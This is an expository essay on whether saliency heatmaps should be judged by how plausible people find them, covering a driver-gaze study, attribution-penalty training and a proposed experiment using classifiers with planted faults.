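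People do not always choose the parts of an image that people need to recognize it. Müller and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which participants ranked pieces of a scene by relevance. The participants put the main object first and left out its surroundings. Other people then needed more pieces to identify the scene with this ranking than with an attribution method's ranking. An annotator who outlines only the object may therefore leave out context that they would also rely on.

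### Gaze maps that looked more human than real gaze

Plausibility judgements are easier to check when the correct answer is known. In *From Scene to Object*, Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built DualGaze-VLM, a model that predicts where drivers look, and trained it on road scenes with recorded eye movements. They showed 20 people with varying driving experience 60 maps of real gaze and 60 maps from the model, laid over the driving scenes. The participants judged whether each map came from a human driver.

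People took 88.22% of the model's maps to be human, but only 55.86% of the maps that really were. They therefore identified the source correctly about 34% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ke and colleagues conclude that the model's maps looked more rational and plausible than the recorded data.

The abstract describes 88.22% as a share of the evaluators, but the results section describes it as a share of the maps. With 1,200 judgements of each kind, neither percentage gives a whole number of answers, so some answers may be missing. These problems are too small to explain the 32-point gap.

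The instructions may explain more of it, because Ke and colleagues told people to judge whether a map fitted the logic of a real driver's attention. Real drivers glance at things that do not matter and stare at the middle of the road, and a map of this may look less logical than a tidy highlight on a pedestrian. The participants may have been quite good at recognising what a driver ought to look at, even though they were poor at recognising what drivers had looked at. The model's maps matched the recorded gaze only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.61 in normal driving and 0.47 in accident scenes.

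The study's maps predict human attention and do not explain a classifier's decision, as saliency heatmaps are meant to, so the study cannot show whether people prefer unfaithful explanations. It also tested only one model's maps. The result is still a reason for caution about using plausibility as a measure, because people preferred the predictions to actual records even though they know human attention from experience. They have no such experience of a neural network, so their sense of what looks right is unlikely to be a better test of a heatmap's accuracy.

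### What plausibility is good for

Even a faithful heatmap is uninformative if nobody can interpret it. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), in its account of LIME, calls an explanation "useless unless it is interpretable". For example, a trained classifier could find signs of a fault in the heatmaps of Cardozo and colleagues that a person would often miss. Confusing heatmaps can also do harm. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2019) in which explanations that made no sense to people lowered their trust in a system even when it performed well.

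This is a good argument for heatmaps that people can read, but a readable heatmap can still surprise them. Anyone can see that map A highlights the snow. A dark square from an XRAI segment is hard to read because the rest of the office is missing, and highlighting that area in the whole photograph would probably fix this. Neither heatmap has to match people's expectations to be readable. A rating question such as "does this explain the husky?" mixes the two qualities, which could be separated by asking one question about what the heatmap highlights and another about whether that is a good reason.

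The case for judging heatmaps by their agreement with people is stronger when designers want the model to use the same kind of evidence people use. Some researchers add a penalty during training if a model's attributions fall on evidence that people consider irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Rieger and colleagues (2020) in which this penalty helped models avoid false cues, and Müller and colleagues cite several studies in which human attention data improved a network's performance. If a hospital needs a network to diagnose from the lungs, a heatmap that highlights areas outside them is a sign that the training failed.

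Even then, the expectation applies to the model, and the heatmap is only a way to check it. Training against heatmaps may also make them a less trustworthy check, because a network could reduce the penalty by changing its attributions without changing the evidence it relies on. Adebayo and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers manipulated explanations quite easily. The hospital would need a separate test, such as adding and removing the suspected cue, before it took a plausible heatmap as proof that the training had worked.

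### A test with hidden faults

Most of these studies do not compare the two policies in dispute, choosing heatmaps for how convincing people find them and choosing them for their accuracy. An experiment could compare them directly. Researchers would train pairs of classifiers, one sound and one with a planted fault, and confirm the difference with a test like the spurious score. They would then select two methods from a common set of attribution methods, the one whose heatmaps people rate highest and the one whose heatmaps best match the known evidence. Participants would see heatmaps from one of the two methods, or none, with no hint that anything might be wrong. They would then decide whether to release the classifier and say what they thought it relied on.

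The results would depend heavily on the choice of classifiers. If every fault were as conspicuous as snow, the experiment would favor accurate heatmaps, so some faults should lie on the object and others should be invisible, like the blur. Some of the sound classifiers should use legitimate evidence that most people would not think of. Otherwise, participants could do well by rejecting anything unfamiliar, and the experiment would miss cases where a surprising heatmap leads people to reject a sound classifier.

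The main results would be the shares of faulty and sound classifiers that people reject. If people shown the convincing heatmaps missed more faults without rejecting fewer sound classifiers, developers would have little reason to consider plausibility when choosing a debugging method. If both groups caught the same number of faults, the fear that plausible heatmaps hide faults would be exaggerated, at least for those kinds of fault. If accurate heatmaps mainly caused people to reject sound classifiers, developers would need a way to check a surprising highlight before acting on it.

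Such a study would have to be large. If each person judged one faulty classifier, it would need roughly 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. Adebayo and colleagues had 200 people for 16 combinations of explanation, classifier and warning, so they could have missed a difference of this size.
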